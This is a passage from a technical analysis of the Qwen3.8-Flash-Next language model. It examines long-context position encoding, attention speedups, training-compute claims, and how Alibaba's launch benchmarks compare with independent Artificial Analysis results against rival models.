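The drop begins at 262,144 tokens, where Flash-Next's native context window ends. The version with full attention drops even further, so the main cause can't be that QSA skips most of the text. The way the model represents position is a more likely cause.

Attention by itself has no sense of order. Flash-Next's 12 attention layers supply it through rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats 64 of the 256 numbers in each query and key as 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the layer compares a query with a key, the difference between their angles reveals how far apart the tokens are. The settings in Unsloth's copy of the model card give pair $j$, counted from 0 to 31, a rotation of

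$$\theta_j = 10^{-7j/32}$$

radians per token. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens. The slowest turns by only 2.5 degrees over the entire native window, and ten of the 32 pairs never complete a full turn within it. At position 600,000, those ten pairs reach angles that didn't occur in training on texts of up to 256K tokens.

YaRN, the extension method that Alibaba recommends, slows these pairs down. To cover a million tokens, the user sets a scaling factor of 4.0. With YaRN's usual settings, the 10 slowest pairs rotate at a quarter of their normal speed, the 15 fastest stay as they are, and the 7 in between slow down by less. For the slowest pairs, position 1,000,000 gets the angle that position 250,000 had in training. This keeps their angles within the range used in training, but tokens that are far apart now differ by smaller angles and are harder to tell apart.

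This could explain why results on the two tests differ. Three-quarters of the numbers in each key carry no position information, so a layer can match a rare word by content even at distances that did not occur in training. That is enough for many RULER tasks. MRCR also requires tracking the order of eight similar passages, which depends much more on position. QSA may do better than full attention at these lengths because it removes most of the irrelevant tokens before their unfamiliar angles can disturb the result.

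The technical report doesn't mention YaRN, so it's unclear whether Qwen used it in these tests. If Qwen did, the scores of 40.53 and 26.44 show how well the extension works. If Qwen ran the model past its native window without rescaling, YaRN might improve the scores. Repeating the test on the released weights with and without YaRN would settle this.

Qwen tried leaving position information out of the attention layers, which would have left no RoPE angles to rescale. This made little difference during pre-training, but after post-training the model was much more likely to generate text endlessly, so Qwen kept RoPE.

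### What this means for the hosted million-token window

Alibaba Cloud calls the hosted Flash's million-token window native, so Alibaba may have trained that version further on longer texts. It could also have used YaRN and called the result native. Alibaba's launch tables don't include a long-context test for either model.

No one has published a retrieval score for Flash, so its million-token window is best understood as the largest request the service accepts. Flash-Next's scores suggest that searching for a distinctive name or number in 800,000 tokens will usually work, but they are no evidence that the hosted model can reliably answer questions about the order of similar events, such as which of eight revisions of a contract clause came sixth. For such questions, it would be better to split the text into parts of under 256K tokens or have the model search it with tools.

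In thinking mode, Alibaba Cloud allows up to 983,616 tokens of input, which leaves 16,384 of the million-token context for the thinking and the answer. The thinking can run to 262,144 tokens and the answer to 131,072, so a user who wants to leave room for both in full can enter only about 607,000 tokens.

The main tests in Alibaba's launch results for coding used a 256K window, so most of the results depend on good retrieval within that window rather than on the extended range. Scores on both RULER and MRCR are high at those lengths.

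### The cost of YaRN on short inputs

The common open-source programs for running Flash-Next use static YaRN, which applies the same scaling factor to every input. With a factor of 4.0, even a 5,000-token request gets the slowed rotations, though it easily fits in the native window. The slowest pairs then rotate as if two sentences 400 tokens apart were only 100 tokens apart, while the fastest pairs still rotate by the amount for 400. This mismatch was absent from the model's original training, so performance on short texts may suffer.

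Alibaba therefore advises users to turn on YaRN only when they need it and to choose the smallest sufficient factor, such as 2.0 for texts of about 524,000 tokens. *Qwen/Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running language models, also recommends checking quality on shorter texts before making the million-token setting the default. Neither Alibaba nor the guide reports the size of the loss, so it could be negligible. If the hosted Flash uses static YaRN, the loss affects all its users, including those who never send a long text. Alibaba could instead avoid the loss by choosing the factor according to the length of each request.

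Qwen also measured QSA's own effect on short tasks. On eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages and code, the version with QSA averaged 76.8 and the one with full attention averaged 75.9. The QSA version scored higher on seven of the tests and 0.7 points lower on the multilingual test MMMLU.

The result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how well the indexer selects. When the text has no more than 2,048 tokens, QSA selects all of it and works the same way as full attention. Many test questions are shorter than that, so the 0.9-point advantage probably reflects differences between two training runs. RULER is better evidence for texts of middle length because it starts at 4K tokens, where QSA already leaves out half of the text. Its average of 99.89 up to 128K suggests that the indexer rarely misses what it needs at these lengths.

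### Reasoning over documents: AA-LCR

Finding a planted sentence is only a small part of what people want from a model that reads long documents. Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications, tested 18 earlier models for its report *Context Rot* and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Many such models had nearly perfect scores on standard tests with planted items.

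Artificial Analysis (2025) designed its Long Context Reasoning benchmark, AA-LCR, to be closer to real work. It describes the benchmark as 100 questions about sets of real documents, with about 100,000 tokens in each set. The model has to work out the answers from several passages because the documents don't state them.

For example, a question might be about which of three companies increased its profit margin the most over two years, when their reports give only revenue and costs. The model has to find 12 figures, calculate six margins and compare the changes. Retrieval is harder than in RULER because the question doesn't contain the words "revenue" or "costs", so the model must figure out what to look for. A single wrong figure or calculation can make the answer wrong.

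On version 1.1 of the test, Flash-Next scores 80% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scores 77% at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. If version 1.1 also has 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the two models are effectively tied. The result is still useful because an outside company tested the released, post-trained model on real documents.

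At around 100,000 tokens, Flash-Next's architecture retrieves almost everything in RULER and scores about 96 on MRCR, yet the released model gets one in five AA-LCR questions wrong. Most of those errors probably come from deciding what to look for and combining the evidence, not from failing to locate a passage. AA-LCR does not test the extended range, because its inputs fill less than half of the native window. Artificial Analysis included AA-LCR in version 4.3 of its composite Intelligence Index, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does not list it among the nine tests for version 5.0.1.

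### Speed at long context

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that at a million tokens, QSA is 7.6 times as fast as full attention when the model reads its input and 4.9 times as fast when it generates text. These figures cover only the attention kernels, the programs that compute attention on the chip, including the indexer's search. Qwen measured reading with the input split into 16K-token chunks, and generation with four requests at once and three steps of drafting tokens ahead. The speedups begin at 64K tokens and grow with length, so they are smaller in an agent run that stays within 256K.

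They are also far smaller than the 80-fold reduction in multiplications calculated above. Full attention consists of large, regular calculations that chips perform efficiently. QSA has to rank 250,000 scores and then collect data from up to 512 scattered places in memory, which probably takes up much of the time saved by doing fewer multiplications.

The gain for the whole system is different again, because attention is only part of the work. The model also has to run its experts and its GDN layers, which QSA doesn't speed up. If attention takes up a share $f$ of the original time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole system becomes faster by a factor of

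$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With $s=7.6$, the factor is 4.6 if attention took 90% of the time, but only 1.8 if it took half. LMSYS measured a similar effect with another operation, which combines Flash-Next's four parallel streams of data between layers. A new kernel made that operation 2.05 times as fast, but the system produced only 7.6% more tokens per second. By the formula, the operation had taken about 14% of the time.

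NVIDIA reports that in Alibaba's whole-system test, Flash-Next processed input 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3.7-Plus with a context of a million tokens. This is more than the 7.6-fold kernel speedup, but the test compares two different models, and Qwen3.7-Plus uses almost three times as many active parameters per token.

The test also assumed that 90% of the input was already in a cache. This is common in agent runs, where each request repeats the earlier conversation and adds a little at the end. The system then has to process only 100,000 new tokens, but for each one it must still search the 900,000 or more that came before. Attention therefore makes up a larger share of the work than it would without the cache, which favours a model with QSA. The factor probably won't be the same for a million-token document submitted for the first time.

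The vLLM guide cites higher kernel speedups from Qwen, 10.2 and 6.6 times at a million tokens. The difference could come from different hardware or settings, but the guide doesn't specify either. The figures of 7.6 and 4.9 times are better to use because Qwen published their test conditions.

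## Gains over earlier Qwen models

Alibaba's launch tables include two older Qwen models. Qwen3.7-Plus, a proprietary model that LLM Stats dates to 31 May 2026, has about three times as many total and active parameters as Flash-Next's main model. Qwen3.8-27B came out 12 days before Flash-Next. After post-training, Flash-Next scores far higher than Qwen3.7-Plus on many agentic tasks, but their base models have almost the same average score.

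### The base models

A base model hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, so testers often put a few solved examples before each question to get the model to continue the pattern with an answer. Qwen used three to eight examples on 11 of the 14 tests in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 90.36 | 87.51 | 90.43 |
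| MMLU-Redux | MMLU questions with corrected answers | 90.68 | 87.26 | 91.47 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 73.23 | 68.60 | 70.90 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines | 51.36 | 44.86 | 48.42 |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 90.87 | 89.56 | 89.41 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.42 | 45.01 | 51.52 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 93.29 | 93.18 | 92.95 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 72.78 | 60.54 | 74.38 |
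| EvalPlus | Short Python programs | 78.76 | 76.05 | 78.06 |
| MultiPL-E | Short programs in eight languages | 79.09 | 74.50 | 81.68 |
| SWEBench-Pretrain | Patches for real projects | 50.99 | 41.66 | 49.24 |
| MGSM | Grade-school mathematics in several languages | 89.33 | 86.37 | 85.42 |
| MMMLU | MMLU in translation | 84.86 | 79.74 | 84.53 |
| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge in many languages | 78.40 | 74.37 | 78.90 |

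Flash-Next leads Qwen3.8-27B on all 14 tests, by 4.7 points on average. The lead ranges from 0.1 points on GSM8K, where all three models score about 93, to 12.2 on MATH.

Flash-Next beats Qwen3.7-Plus on eight tests and trails it on six, by at most 2.6 points. Its average is 76.8, compared with 76.2 for the older model. In their own experiments, Qwen's researchers treated gaps of about half a point between such averages as probable noise, so these two base models are best considered equal.

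The launch coverage in 凤凰网 is more flattering. It names three tests on which the Flash-Next base model beat Qwen3.7-Plus: SuperGPQA for general ability, GSM8K for mathematics and SWEBench-Pretrain for coding. Flash-Next trails by 1.6 points on MATH and 2.6 points on MultiPL-E, which also cover mathematics and coding.

### What SWEBench-Pretrain measures

SWEBench-Pretrain is Qwen's variant of SWE-bench for base models. Qwen gives the model a description of the problem and the relevant code files, asks for a patch, and calculates how closely the patch's text resembles the reference patch. Unlike the SWE-bench tests described earlier, which run the model's patch to check whether it works, SWEBench-Pretrain doesn't run any code.

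Suppose a function should return a number, or zero if the number is negative, and the reference patch contains the line `return max(x, 0)`. Qwen doesn't specify its formula, but a common one doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two texts. Two possible answers would then score as follows:

- `return min(x, 0)` scores 87.5%, although it gives the wrong result for every number except zero.
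- `return x if x > 0 else 0` scores only 55%, although it is correct.

Flash-Next's score of 50.99 therefore means its patches were on average about 51% similar to the reference patches, not that half of them worked. The model also didn't have to find the right files or react to failed tests, two tasks that take up much of a real agent run.

Qwen presumably chose this measure because a base model can't reliably operate tools. Most agent runs would fail, and with pass rates near zero, it would be hard to tell which model is better. A similarity score gives some credit for nearly every attempt.

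Base-model scores don't reliably predict how the finished models rank. Qwen3.8-27B's base model trails that of Qwen3.7-Plus by 7.6 points on SWEBench-Pretrain, but after post-training, Qwen3.8-27B leads by 5.9 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 25.7 on DeepSWE.

### The claim of one ninth of the training compute

Qwen puts the compute for training Flash-Next's base model at roughly one ninth of that for Qwen3.7-Plus. The estimate follows from a standard rule. For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With $N$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is

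$$C \approx 6ND$$

Flash-Next has about a third of the active parameters and trained on about a third of the tokens, so it used about a ninth of the training compute. With the exact parameter counts, the ratio is $\frac{6}{17}\times\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.118$, or about 1/8.5. Qwen doesn't publish the number of training tokens for either model, so outsiders can't check the token ratio.

The rule leaves out the computation for attention, which is small for short texts but large for long ones. With full attention and a sequence of 256K tokens, Flash-Next's 12 attention layers would need about 19 billion multiplications for an average token, three times the number of its active parameters. QSA, which Flash-Next used in the last stage of its long-context training, avoids most of this work, so counting attention could even make the comparison more favourable to Flash-Next.

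The estimate also excludes post-training. Qwen describes the post-training of the earlier Qwen3.5 as reinforcement learning "across million-agent environments". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Generating long agent runs can take a lot of compute, and Qwen gives no figure for Flash-Next's post-training compute.

It also doesn't include the experiments behind the design. Qwen trained a model with 0.89B active parameters five times, on 4 trillion tokens each time, to choose the batch size (the amount of text processed before each update of the parameters). It also trained a model with 7B active parameters five times, on 419 billion tokens each time, to check the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. By the same rule, these ten runs took as much compute as training Flash-Next on 5.4 trillion tokens.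 Their effect on the ratio is unclear, because Qwen3.7-Plus presumably needed experiments too, and some of the new ones will also benefit Qwen4.

The press reported the estimate as a financial cost. The English-language outlet Pandaily put a training cost of one ninth in the headline of its launch report, and 凤凰网 cites Alibaba as saying training costs fell by nearly 90%. Qwen's technical report also uses the word "cost" once for the same comparison.

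But doing a ninth of the operations doesn't necessarily cut the cost to a ninth, because chips cost money even while they wait for data. Flash-Next has features that increase the amount of data to move, such as the four parallel streams between its layers and its 512 small experts per layer. Qwen hasn't published the chip-hours for either model, which would be a much better basis for a claim about cost.

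### The full tally after post-training

The launch tables have 22 rows, and five of them give two scores for each Qwen model, which makes 27 comparisons with each older model. Earlier sections gave the scores from 14 rows. The other eight mostly cover knowledge, reasoning, and image and video understanding. The scores again come from Unsloth's copy of the model card.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
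|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| HLE | Very hard questions from many fields | 35.9 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| ERQA | Reasoning about physical scenes for robots | 72.3 | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| LVBench | Long videos | 76.6 | 72.4 | 76.2 |
| RealWorldQA | Photographs of everyday scenes | 88.5 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
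| MathVision, without CI | Mathematics problems with images | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| MathVision, with CI | The same | 95.7 | 94.6 | 88.7 |
| CharXiv, without CI | Charts from scientific papers | 84.6 | 83.7 | 85.8 |
| CharXiv, with CI | The same | 90.6 | 90.2 | 85.9 |

"CI" most likely stands for code interpreter, a tool that lets the model run short programs, for instance to enlarge part of an image or do a calculation.

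Flash-Next beats Qwen3.7-Plus on 26 of 27 tests and loses by 1.2 points on CharXiv without the code interpreter. It also beats Qwen3.8-27B on 26 of 27 tests and ties on OSWorld 2.0, where both models fully completed 19.4% of the tasks. The claim that Flash-Next beats Qwen3.8-27B on every test is true of the base models but not of the finished ones.

Eight of the 26 leads over Qwen3.8-27B are smaller than two points, as are six of those over Qwen3.7-Plus. Reruns alone can change a score by about that much. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B lists Qwen3.7-Plus at 57.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The card for Flash-Next, published twelve days later, lists the same model at 55.8 with the same harness, temperature and context window. With the earlier score, Flash-Next's lead on that test would be 4.9 points instead of 6.7.

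Still, nearly all the differences point the same way, and luck in individual tests wouldn't produce that pattern between equally good models. The selection of tests is a bigger concern. Seven benchmarks from the Qwen3.8-27B card are missing from Flash-Next's:

- Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work on a command line
- QwenSWEBench, an in-house coding test
- SWE-MM, which tests software engineering with images
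- OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use
- WebArena-Verified, which tests browser use
- BabyVision, which tests visual reasoning
- OmniDocBench 1.5, which tests reading documents

Alibaba added four other tests, including OSWorld 2.0, which probably replaced OSWorld-Verified because Qwen3.8-27B had already scored 84.3 on the older version. Alibaba may have had similarly good reasons to drop the rest, or Flash-Next may have done worse on some of them. The weights are public, so anyone could run the six missing public tests to check whether it did.

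### Where the lead over Qwen3.7-Plus is large

Flash-Next leads Qwen3.7-Plus by 42.2 points on DeepSWE, 28.1 on JobBench and 22.9 on Toolathlon Verified, but by only 1.4 on GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so that lead amounts to about three questions and is well within sampling error.

Part of the contrast comes from how much room each benchmark left for improvement. Qwen3.7-Plus scores 90.3 on GPQA Diamond, so no model could beat it by more than 9.7 points. But Flash-Next leads by just 1.2 points on HLE, where there was plenty of room. The improvement equals 51% of the points that Qwen3.7-Plus missed on DeepSWE, 39% on JobBench, 14% on GPQA Diamond and 2% on HLE. Flash-Next is much better than the older model at long tasks, but its knowledge and reasoning are about the same.

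Flash-Next makes much better use of a code interpreter than Qwen3.7-Plus does, though it isn't noticeably better at reading images. Both models answered the same MathVision and CharXiv questions with and without the tool. Without it, they score within 1.2 points of each other on both tests. With it, Flash-Next gains 5.1 points on MathVision and 6.0 on CharXiv, while Qwen3.7-Plus loses 1.6 on MathVision and gains 0.1 on CharXiv.

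### Post-training or architecture

Developers teach models to use tools and finish long tasks mainly in post-training. The base models are level and the largest leads are on these skills, so better post-training is the natural explanation. As further evidence, Qwen3.8-27B also benefits from the code interpreter, gaining 4.6 and 6.5 points, even though it uses the older architecture and has none of Flash-Next's new components.

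Qwen's card for Qwen3.6-27B, the April 2026 predecessor of Qwen3.8-27B, lists the same 64 layers, width and layer arrangement. In less than four months, the score rose from 13.3 to 42.2 on DeepSWE and from 21.8 to 33.4 on JobBench, but only from 87.8 to 89.2 on GPQA Diamond. A new architecture can't have caused these gains, which follow much the same pattern as Flash-Next's lead over Qwen3.7-Plus. Post-training may not account for all of the improvement, because Qwen could also have changed the pre-training data.

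A small Qwen model had already overtaken a large one at coding without the new architecture. According to Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6-27B beat the 397B version of Qwen3.5 on every major coding benchmark, for example by 77.2 to 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

The new architecture's clearest benefit is that the base model takes less compute to train. In tests on models with 25B parameters, replacing the usual single stream between layers with Flash-Next's four gated streams raised the average over nine benchmarks from 50.9 to 54.7. In another experiment, the n-gram table raised it from 45.4 to 47.9. Better settings for batch size and learning rate also contributed to the saving in compute. When Qwen trained a 156B model on a fixed number of tokens, they raised its average over seven tests from 56.4 to 60.6.

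To measure the two effects properly, one would need four models. Let $s(b,p)$ be the score of base model $b$ after post-training $p$, with 0 for the old version of each and 1 for the new. The lead then splits into two parts:

$$s(1,1)-s(0,0)=\big[s(0,1)-s(0,0)\big]+\big[s(1,1)-s(0,1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from new post-training on the old base model, and the second is the further gain from the new base model. Alibaba has published DeepSWE scores for $s(1,1)$ (58.7) and $s(0,0)$ (16.5), but not for $s(0,1)$, which is Qwen3.7-Plus's base model with Flash-Next's post-training.

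Qwen3.8-27B can serve as a rough substitute because it combines the older architecture with recent post-training. It accounts for 25.7 points, or 61%, of Flash-Next's lead on DeepSWE. The share is 72% on Toolathlon Verified but only 21% on JobBench. These figures are crude, since Qwen3.8-27B has a weaker base model than Qwen3.7-Plus and may not have had the same post-training as Flash-Next. The low share on JobBench could come from Flash-Next's stronger base model or from extra training on office work.

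Even with better substitutes, the split above would depend on which change comes first, unless new post-training adds the same number of points to both base models. Qwen found cases where architecture and post-training interact. For example, leaving position information out of the attention layers, as described earlier, did harm only after post-training.

Another involved the four streams. To reduce the amount of data to move, Qwen let each part of a layer read only the two streams it relied on most. This barely affected the loss (the model's error in predicting text) or the benchmark scores in pre-training, but the model was clearly worse after post-training. Varying the restriction from layer to layer didn't help, so Qwen dropped the idea. Another design could likewise have a benefit that appears only after post-training, which the base-model table wouldn't show.

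The architecture could also help indirectly, because a model with fewer active parameters can generate more practice runs for the same money. Some of the apparent gain from post-training may therefore depend on the architecture. QSA is a less likely source of higher scores, because it retrieved information about as well as full attention at the lengths used in the main coding tests.

Post-training, perhaps together with better training data, probably explains most of the lead over Qwen3.7-Plus in coding and tool use. The evidence on office work is too mixed to say. The most direct test would be to give Qwen3.7-Plus's base model the same post-training as Flash-Next. Only Alibaba can do that, because it hasn't released the older model's weights. The result would also be of practical use to Qwen, which says the main bottleneck in its search for better designs is the lack of a low-compute test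 that predicts how models will rank after post-training.

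## Independent tests and rival models

Alibaba chose both the tests and the rival models for its launch tables. Artificial Analysis has since tested Flash-Next on a mostly different set of benchmarks, several of which use private tasks that developers can't train on. Flash-Next matched open-weight models several times its size but scored well below the best closed models.

### The tally in Alibaba's tables

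The language table in Unsloth's copy of the model card covers 12 tests. Flash-Next beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 on nine of the 11 tests with scores for both models, and trails it on NL2Repo-Bench and Agents' Last Exam. Flash-Next beats Claude Opus 4.6 on eight of the nine tests with scores for both. The exception is HLE, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where Opus scores 40.0 and Flash-Next 35.9. Flash-Next also beats Opus on all seven image and video tests for which Alibaba gives both scores.

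If the two models were equally good and each test were an independent coin toss, Flash-Next would win at least nine of 11 tests about 3% of the time and at least eight of nine about 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for either tally. But the calculation assumes that nobody picked the tests with the results in mind, and Alibaba dropped several tests it had used for Qwen3.8-27B.

Many of the margins are also small. Five of the nine leads over DeepSeek are 3.2 points or less. On GPQA Diamond, Flash-Next leads DeepSeek by about two questions out of 198 and Opus by less than one.

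Some of Flash-Next's leads over Opus are large, such as 18.8 points on IFBench, which tests following precise instructions, and 31.5 on ERQA, which tests reasoning about physical scenes. On two image tests, MathVision and CharXiv, Alibaba gave its rivals a small advantage by trying two prompt formats for each and reporting the higher score, while using one fixed prompt for Flash-Next. Flash-Next still leads Opus by 25.1 points on MathVision and 18.6 on CharXiv without a code interpreter.

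Outside results support ranking Flash-Next above DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the DeepSeek model a score of 50 on its composite Intelligence Index on 31 July. Herranz (2026), the founder of the language-technology company Pangeanic, found Flash-Next listed at 56 on 29 August. The index may have shifted slightly between those dates, since GPT-5.6 Luna had 51 on 31 July and 52 on 17 August, but a one-point shift would leave most of the six-point gap.

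Flash-Next soon lost its lead. DeepSeek released a successor, V4.1 Flash, in September, and it ties with Flash-Next on a later version of the index.

### The choice of Claude Opus 4.6

When Flash-Next came out, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Alibaba doesn't explain why it used Opus 4.6. One likely reason is that it could reuse that model's scores from the JobBench and Claw-Eval papers.

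Convenience doesn't explain every choice, though. The JobBench paper also includes a score for Opus 4.7, which would have roughly halved Flash-Next's lead on that test. Alibaba left the Claude column empty for DeepSWE 1.1 and OSWorld 2.0, although other testers had published Opus 4.8 results slightly above Flash-Next's.

Flash-Next is about level with Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo-Bench, but in an outside run, Opus 5 scored 27.2 points higher than Flash-Next.

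The comparison with Opus 4.6, an older flagship, gives people who have used that model a rough idea of what to expect from Flash-Next, which they can download. It doesn't show how far Flash-Next was from the best models available in August 2026, though readers of the launch coverage could easily have thought it did.

### How close Flash-Next comes to Opus 4.8

Alibaba's tables leave out Opus 4.8, so they can't support or refute the claim in 凤凰网's launch report that Flash-Next performs close to that model. The DeepSWE and OSWorld 2.0 results are consistent with the claim, but different testers ran the two models.

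The Intelligence Index is a better check because one company tested both models. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports a score of 56 for Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8 Max and cites Artificial Analysis as rating it on par with Opus 4.8. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists Qwen3.8 Max at 58, so its score changed slightly during the summer. If the score of Opus 4.8 changed with it, Opus scored between 56 and 58 when Flash-Next scored 56.

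The claim therefore holds up reasonably well for average performance. The two models may still not be interchangeable, because a lead in one area can offset a large deficit in another in a composite score.

Flash-Next trails Claude Fable 5 by more than the slight margin that has been claimed. Herranz points out that Fable 5 scored 62 on the same index, six points more than Flash-Next. On the harder version 4.3, the gap is ten points.

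### Version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself. On version 4.3, Flash-Next scores 40 and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 32 at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 40 as well. When Artificial Analysis announced this version, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 53 each.

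| Test | What it tests | Weight | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5 (high) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | Office and knowledge work | 15% | 1587 | 1178 | 1424 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | Tasks from real jobs | 10% | 1647 | 1308 | 1632 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 5% | 56% | 32% | 69% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 10% | 25% | 5% | 27% |
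| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | 51% | 54% | 52% |
| HLE | Very hard questions | 10% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over professional documents | 10% | 16% | 9% | 13% |
| CritPt | Physics | 10% | 11% | 15% | 14% |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | −10 | −4 | −5 |

The long-document test AA-LCR, covered earlier, makes up the remaining 5%.

The weights show where the eight-point lead over Sonnet 5 comes from. An Elo rating is a relative score, explained below, and Artificial Analysis converts a rating $E$ to the scale of the other tests with the formula $(E-500)/2000$. Flash-Next's lead of 409 Elo points on AA-Briefcase therefore adds

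$$100 \times 0.15 \times \frac{409}{2000} \approx 3.1$$

points to its index. The same calculation gives 1.7 points for GDPval-AA v2, 2.0 for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 1.2 for AutomationBench-AA. Together, these four agentic tests account for all eight points, although they carry only 40% of the weight. The differences on the other tests roughly cancel out. An index that tested only knowledge, reasoning and short programs would show the two models about level.

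Sonnet 5 may not have run at its highest effort setting in this comparison, while Flash-Next presumably ran at xhigh, its highest. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists Anthropic's later Sonnet 5.5 at 41 with high effort and 54 with maximum effort on a newer version of the index. If a higher setting improves Sonnet 5's score by a similar amount, Flash-Next's eight-point lead could disappear.

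HLE is the only test in both this index and Alibaba's launch tables. Artificial Analysis measured 38% and Alibaba 35.9%. The two may have used different judges or subsets of questions, but there is no sign here that Alibaba inflated its score.

Flash-Next does poorly on AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize declining to answer. On its scale from −100 to 100, Flash-Next scores −10, which means it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Grok 4.5, which has a slightly lower index, scores 25. An agent that uses Flash-Next should look up facts, such as a tax rate or the name of a software function, rather than rely on the model's memory.

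### Terminal work and scientific code

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent a job to complete through a command line. Its 66 tasks cover software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times and reports the average pass rate, which is 25% for Flash-Next.

Flash-Next's 20-point lead over Sonnet 5 is more than three standard errors, even if the two sets of tasks are treated as unrelated. Its two-point deficit to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is too small to be meaningful with so few tasks. Among frontier models, GPT-6 Astra scores 59.1%, Fable 5.1 52.0% and Opus 5 49.0%. Flash-Next succeeds about half as often as Opus 5.

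This result partly makes up for Alibaba's omission of Terminal Bench 2.1 from its launch tables. Flash-Next's score is close to DeepSeek's and well above Grok 4.5's 11%, so it has no obvious weakness on these tasks compared with models of similar overall ability. Running the smaller Qwen3.8-27B on the same 66 tasks would show whether Flash-Next improved on it.

SciCode contains programming problems from scientific research, divided into smaller steps. Artificial Analysis classifies it as coding, not agentic coding, because the model mainly has to write correct code from a description. Flash-Next trails Sonnet 5 by three points on SciCode, which is probably within sampling error. The contrast with Terminal-Bench suggests that Flash-Next's advantage over Sonnet 5 comes from working through long tasks with tools rather than from writing better code line by line.

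### Business workflows

AutomationBench-AA is a collaboration between Artificial Analysis and Zapier, a company that connects business applications. It has 657 private tasks in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The agent works in simulated applications and has to discover which functions they offer.

An agent's score on each task is the share of objectives it completes, but the score drops to zero if the agent violates a guardrail. For example, an agent might have to update five customer records without emailing anyone who has opted out. It would score 80% for updating four records correctly, but zero if it also emailed someone who had opted out.

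Flash-Next's 56% is an average score, not the share of workflows it finished. GPT-6 Astra averages 68.5% but completes every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of workflows, and Opus 5 does so on 28.3%. Flash-Next's share is probably also well below its 56% average.

This test has 657 tasks, so it can detect much smaller differences than Terminal-Bench can. Flash-Next trails DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 13 points, or about five standard errors, so DeepSeek is clearly better at this kind of work. This is also Flash-Next's clearest loss among the agentic tests in the index, and it is easy to miss because the test has a weight of only 5%.

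### Office work

GDPval-AA v2 uses tasks from real jobs and rates models by Elo, a system first used for chess players. A judge compares two models' work on the same task and picks the better one. After many such comparisons, each model gets a rating that reflects how often it wins and against which opponents. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated $d$ points higher than another has an expected win rate of

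$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Flash-Next is 339 Elo points ahead of Sonnet 5, so judges should prefer its work about 88% of the time. Its 15-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash corresponds to 52%. An Elo rating measures only preference, so both pieces of work in a comparison could be excellent, or both could contain errors that make them unusable.

Flash-Next's high rating may be partly the result of taking more steps per task. According to The Decoder, Qwen3.8 Max, a model from the same generation, gained 468 Elo points over its predecessor on GDPval-AA but took 64 steps per task instead of 14.

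AA-Briefcase has the largest weight of any agentic test in the index. Its rating combines the share of rubric criteria the work meets with separate Elo ratings for analysis quality and presentation. The win-rate formula doesn't apply directly to the combined rating because of the rubric component.

Flash-Next leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 163 points on AA-Briefcase. This is better evidence of strength in office work than its lead over the older DeepSeek model on CoWorkBench, Alibaba's in-house test, because the AA-Briefcase tasks are private and an outside company grades them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also accepts images, so missing image support can't explain its lower rating. The combined rating doesn't show how much of the lead comes from sound analysis and how much from attractive presentation, which matters to anyone who needs correct figures.

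The two office tests together suggest that Flash-Next is at least as good as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at preparing documents, while AutomationBench-AA shows that DeepSeek is better at operating business software. A company choosing between them should look at those tests separately, because both models score 40 on the index despite this difference.

### Why index versions don't mix

Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models improve, and the same model can score very differently from one version to the next. The table below combines scores from several dates. The August scores apparently come from version 4.1.1 or a similar version. The last column comes from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, whose scores match those on pages for version 5.0.2.

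| Model | August 2026 | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57.5 | 42 | 28 |
| Flash-Next | 56 | 40 | – |
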